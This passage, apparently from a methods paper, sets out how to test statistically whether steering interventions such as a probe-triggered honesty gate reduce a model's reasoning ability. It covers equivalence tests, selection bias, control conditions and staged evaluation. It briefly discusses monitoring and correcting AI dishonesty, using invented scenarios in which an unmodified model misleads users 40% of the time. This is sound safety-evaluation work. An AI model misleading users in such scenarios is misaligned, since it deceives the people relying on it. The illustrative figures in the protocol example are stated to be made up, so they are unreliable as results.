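If a developer makes five changes in a row and compares each version only with the one before, all five could pass a two-point margin while the model loses almost ten points in total. The developer should therefore also compare each new version with the original model.

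### When to test for equivalence

A non-inferiority test checks only that any loss in ability is smaller than a set margin, and most operators care only about loss. An equivalence test also checks that any gain is within a margin, so it suits a claim that the intervention leaves ability unchanged. It is also better for checking, for example, that two software setups agree or that a control condition has no effect. An unexpected gain of four points on a control would suggest a fault in the experiment.

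The usual equivalence method runs one test against a loss larger than the margin and another against a gain larger than the margin, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margin on both sides. With 11% flips, no true difference and a two-point margin, it needs about 2,360 questions, slightly more than the non-inferiority test. The non-inferiority test would need only about 1,700 with a 90% interval, so a report should state the interval used.

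An equivalence test with too few questions can only be inconclusive. Bhandari and Wade found in a power analysis that testing a single model on 200 questions per condition had almost no chance of producing an Equivalent verdict. Even if only 10% of questions flip, the 90% interval for one capability cost is about ±3.7 points. That is already wider than their three-point margin, and they were comparing two such costs.

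*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of the exact McNemar test for finding damage. The test can detect small losses that comparing two separate accuracy scores would miss, but it serves a different purpose from the interval and doesn't replace it.

### Choosing the strength on the test questions

Selection bias is a modest concern in the activation-capping results, but it can be large enough to hide a real loss. Suppose a developer tries ten strengths on 500 questions, with 11% flips, and each strength has a true loss of two points. The standard error of each measurement is about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring strength will look on average 2.3 points better than it is, which is enough to hide the loss.

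The errors are usually not independent, because every strength is compared with the same unmodified runs. In a pilot by Kaplan with one unmodified run per prompt, about half the variance was common to all conditions. Shared error shifts all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which strength scores highest. With half the variance shared, the bias in the example falls to about 1.6 points, which is still most of a two-point margin.

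Vitenko's development runs show the size of these swings. In a first screen on 200 questions, four starting points for the same vector changed accuracy by −4.0 to +2.5 points. The one eventually chosen was the one that gained 2.5 points. It lost 0.4 points on 400 development questions, which included the first 200, and 0.8 on the full GSM8K test. The test questions were easier, so the comparison is rough, but much of the early gain was probably luck.

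The developer should choose the strength, the layer, the monitor's threshold and the wording of a prompt on questions separate from those used in the evaluation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each method's strength on the full English evaluation set, which may have made the results at that strength optimistic. They kept each strength fixed for the tests in other languages, where the choice could bias the results less.

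### A protocol for an honesty gate

Suppose a developer wants to add an honesty vector to a reasoning model at every token where an honesty probe fires. The figures here are invented. The developer first writes down the test questions, the analysis and the margins, which are two points over all problems and four points within each of three difficulty levels.

The developer next chooses the strength. On 300 scenarios that give the model a reason to mislead the user, the unmodified model is dishonest in 40% of answers, and the developer wants to reduce this to 10%. A separate judge model, not the probe, scores the answers. The developer picks the lowest strength that reaches 10%, checks it for obvious damage on 400 development problems, and confirms the effect on new scenarios. After that, the vector, threshold and strength stay fixed.

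The alternatives need to match this effect. If the best honesty prompt only gets dishonesty down to 20%, the developer also runs the gate at a strength that gives 20%, so that the two face each other on equal terms. The full set of controls is:

| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model, several attempts | Measures flips caused by sampling alone |
| Gate running at zero strength | Exposes errors in the gate's code |
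| Random vector of equal length, same gate | Tests whether any push of that size does harm |
| Honesty prompt | Tests whether a simpler method would do |
| Honesty vector with random firing | Tests whether the monitor's choice of tokens helps |
| Slightly compressed model | Tests whether a small real loss would show |

The zero-strength condition is useful because code that should have no effect often has one. Kaplan included a condition that provably leaves the model's output distribution unchanged, apart from rounding, and it exposed two bugs during development. On Llama-3.1-8B, it still scored 0.14 points below the unmodified model, with an interval that excluded zero. The gap was concentrated on hard problems, and Kaplan couldn't fully explain it.

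A purely random vector is a weak control, and Yang and colleagues use a better one. They shuffle the labels of the training examples and build a vector from the shuffled data in the usual way. The resulting vector comes from real activations but has no intended meaning. The developer can scale it to the honesty vector's length.

Random firing should match the gate's bursts as well as its rate. A simple way is to record where the gate fired in one answer and fire at the same positions in another answer of similar length.

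For the main test, the developer uses 1,200 new competition problems, 400 at each difficulty level, and the model attempts each problem four times. In a pilot, two runs of the unmodified model disagreed on 20% of problems, so this sample is probably large enough for the two-point margin. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, the developer adds 300 chains of 15 easy problems each. If the unmodified model completes 85% of the chains, one attempt at each chain gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about six points.

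Suppose the gate loses 0.4 points overall (with an interval from a gain of 1.0 to a loss of 1.8) and 0.9 points on the hardest level (from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 3.3). If the two easier levels also stay within four points, the gate passes. The developer required all the margins to hold, so testing several doesn't require a correction. It would if passing any one of them were enough.

Suppose also that the gate fired in only 3% of the answers. Even if every edited answer had failed, accuracy could hardly have fallen by more than three points, so the test has measured the gate's false alarms more than the vector's effect on reasoning. The developer should therefore force the gate open on 300 of the problems. If accuracy then falls by ten points, the gate is still safe for ordinary mathematics, but the model may reason badly in the conversations where the gate fires most often.

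A fair summary for users would be "At a strength that reduces dishonest answers from 40% to 10%, this gate lowers competition mathematics scores by less than two points, but reasoning is worse while the gate is active."

### What to report

Readers need the following details to judge such a claim.

| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| Layer and tokens edited | A vector that edits one token per question has little chance to do harm |
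| Firing rate, per token and per answer | A good score may only mean that the gate stayed shut |
| How the developer chose the strength | Choosing on the test questions hides part of the loss |
| Token limit | A low limit penalises whichever condition writes more |
| Termination failures | Accuracy can understate a breakdown |
| Output length | Shorter reasoning points to missing checks, and unchanged length to other damage |
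| Language switching | Word counts in one language miss reasoning in another |
| Results by difficulty | The average depends on the mix of easy and hard problems |
| Flips in both directions | Equal gains and losses can cancel in the average |
| Intervals, and the unit resampled | Treating repeated attempts as new questions makes intervals too narrow |
| Number of vectors and seeds | A result for one vector or training run may not hold for the next |
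| Grader audit | Steering can change how the model presents its answer |
| Hardware and software | The same model can score differently on another machine |

Termination failures are easy to miss when accuracy still looks acceptable. When Vitenko reversed the vector at full strength, the share of outputs that hit the token limit rose from under 1% to 55%, but accuracy fell by only five points. Language switching can also hide an intervention's effects. When Vitenko instead blocked the English words that open a doubt paragraph, the model in one example still checked its answer, but in Chinese, so the count of English doubt paragraphs was zero.

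Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME scores differed by up to eight points. Some of the difference is probably sampling noise, since the test is so small, but it is still reason enough to run every condition on the same machines.

For tasks without a checkable answer, the audit has to cover the judge. Kaplan had the judge model rate 20% of the answers twice, and in the Qwen experiment the two ratings were identical 86% of the time. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance in a paired comparison, so adding prompts would narrow the intervals far more than finding a more consistent judge.

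The report should also include changes of plan, as Bhandari and Wade do in a dated list, so that readers can check whether a change had a reason other than an unwelcome result.

### Testing in stages

These evaluations require more compute than most groups will use to check for side effects. With 12,000 tokens per output, 1,200 problems and four attempts per problem, each condition takes about 58 million tokens. Comparing 20 combinations of method and strength would take about 1.3 billion tokens, including the unmodified model and smaller runs for the controls.

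Most of the 20 don't need the full test, because short tests can reject the worst of them first:

| Stage | Test | Tokens | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 settings on 1,000 short problems, one attempt | 38 million | The rejected settings lose too much on short tasks |
| 2 | 4 settings on 300 hard problems, four attempts | 72 million | Loss on long, hard problems is below five points |
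| 3 | 1 setting on 1,200 new hard problems, four attempts, plus controls on 300 | 187 million | Loss is below two points for this model, vector, token limit and mix of tasks |
| 4 | Stage 3 with rebuilt vectors or new training runs | Several times stage 3 | The method preserves capability on these tasks |

The first three stages take about 300 million tokens, less than a quarter of what the full comparison takes. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, they cost about $600, compared with about $2,600 for the full comparison.

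Stage 1 can use a simple rule, such as rejecting any setting with a measured loss above two points. With a 10% flip rate, the standard error is one point, so this rule would wrongly reject about 2% of harmless settings and pass about 2% of those with a true loss of four points. Passing justifies only a longer test. The developer also has to confirm that the intervention can affect the score, because otherwise every setting will pass.

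In stage 2, the developer looks for large losses, runaway outputs and changes of language. The five-point claim holds only if the whole interval is below five points. The claim is somewhat optimistic for a setting picked as the best of four, so stage 3 needs new problems.

The random-vector and random-firing controls show where a loss comes from, so the developer can skip them if the gate passes easily, unless the claim is that the monitor picks the right tokens. The zero-strength gate and the compressed model are always necessary because they check whether the test itself works.

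Staging doesn't help when there are too few tasks. With 500 software-repair tasks and 20% flips, a harmless intervention has an 80% chance of passing only if the margin is at least 5.6 points. Until larger sets exist, a developer who tests an agent once on each task should claim at most that the loss is below six points, or run repeated attempts at higher cost.
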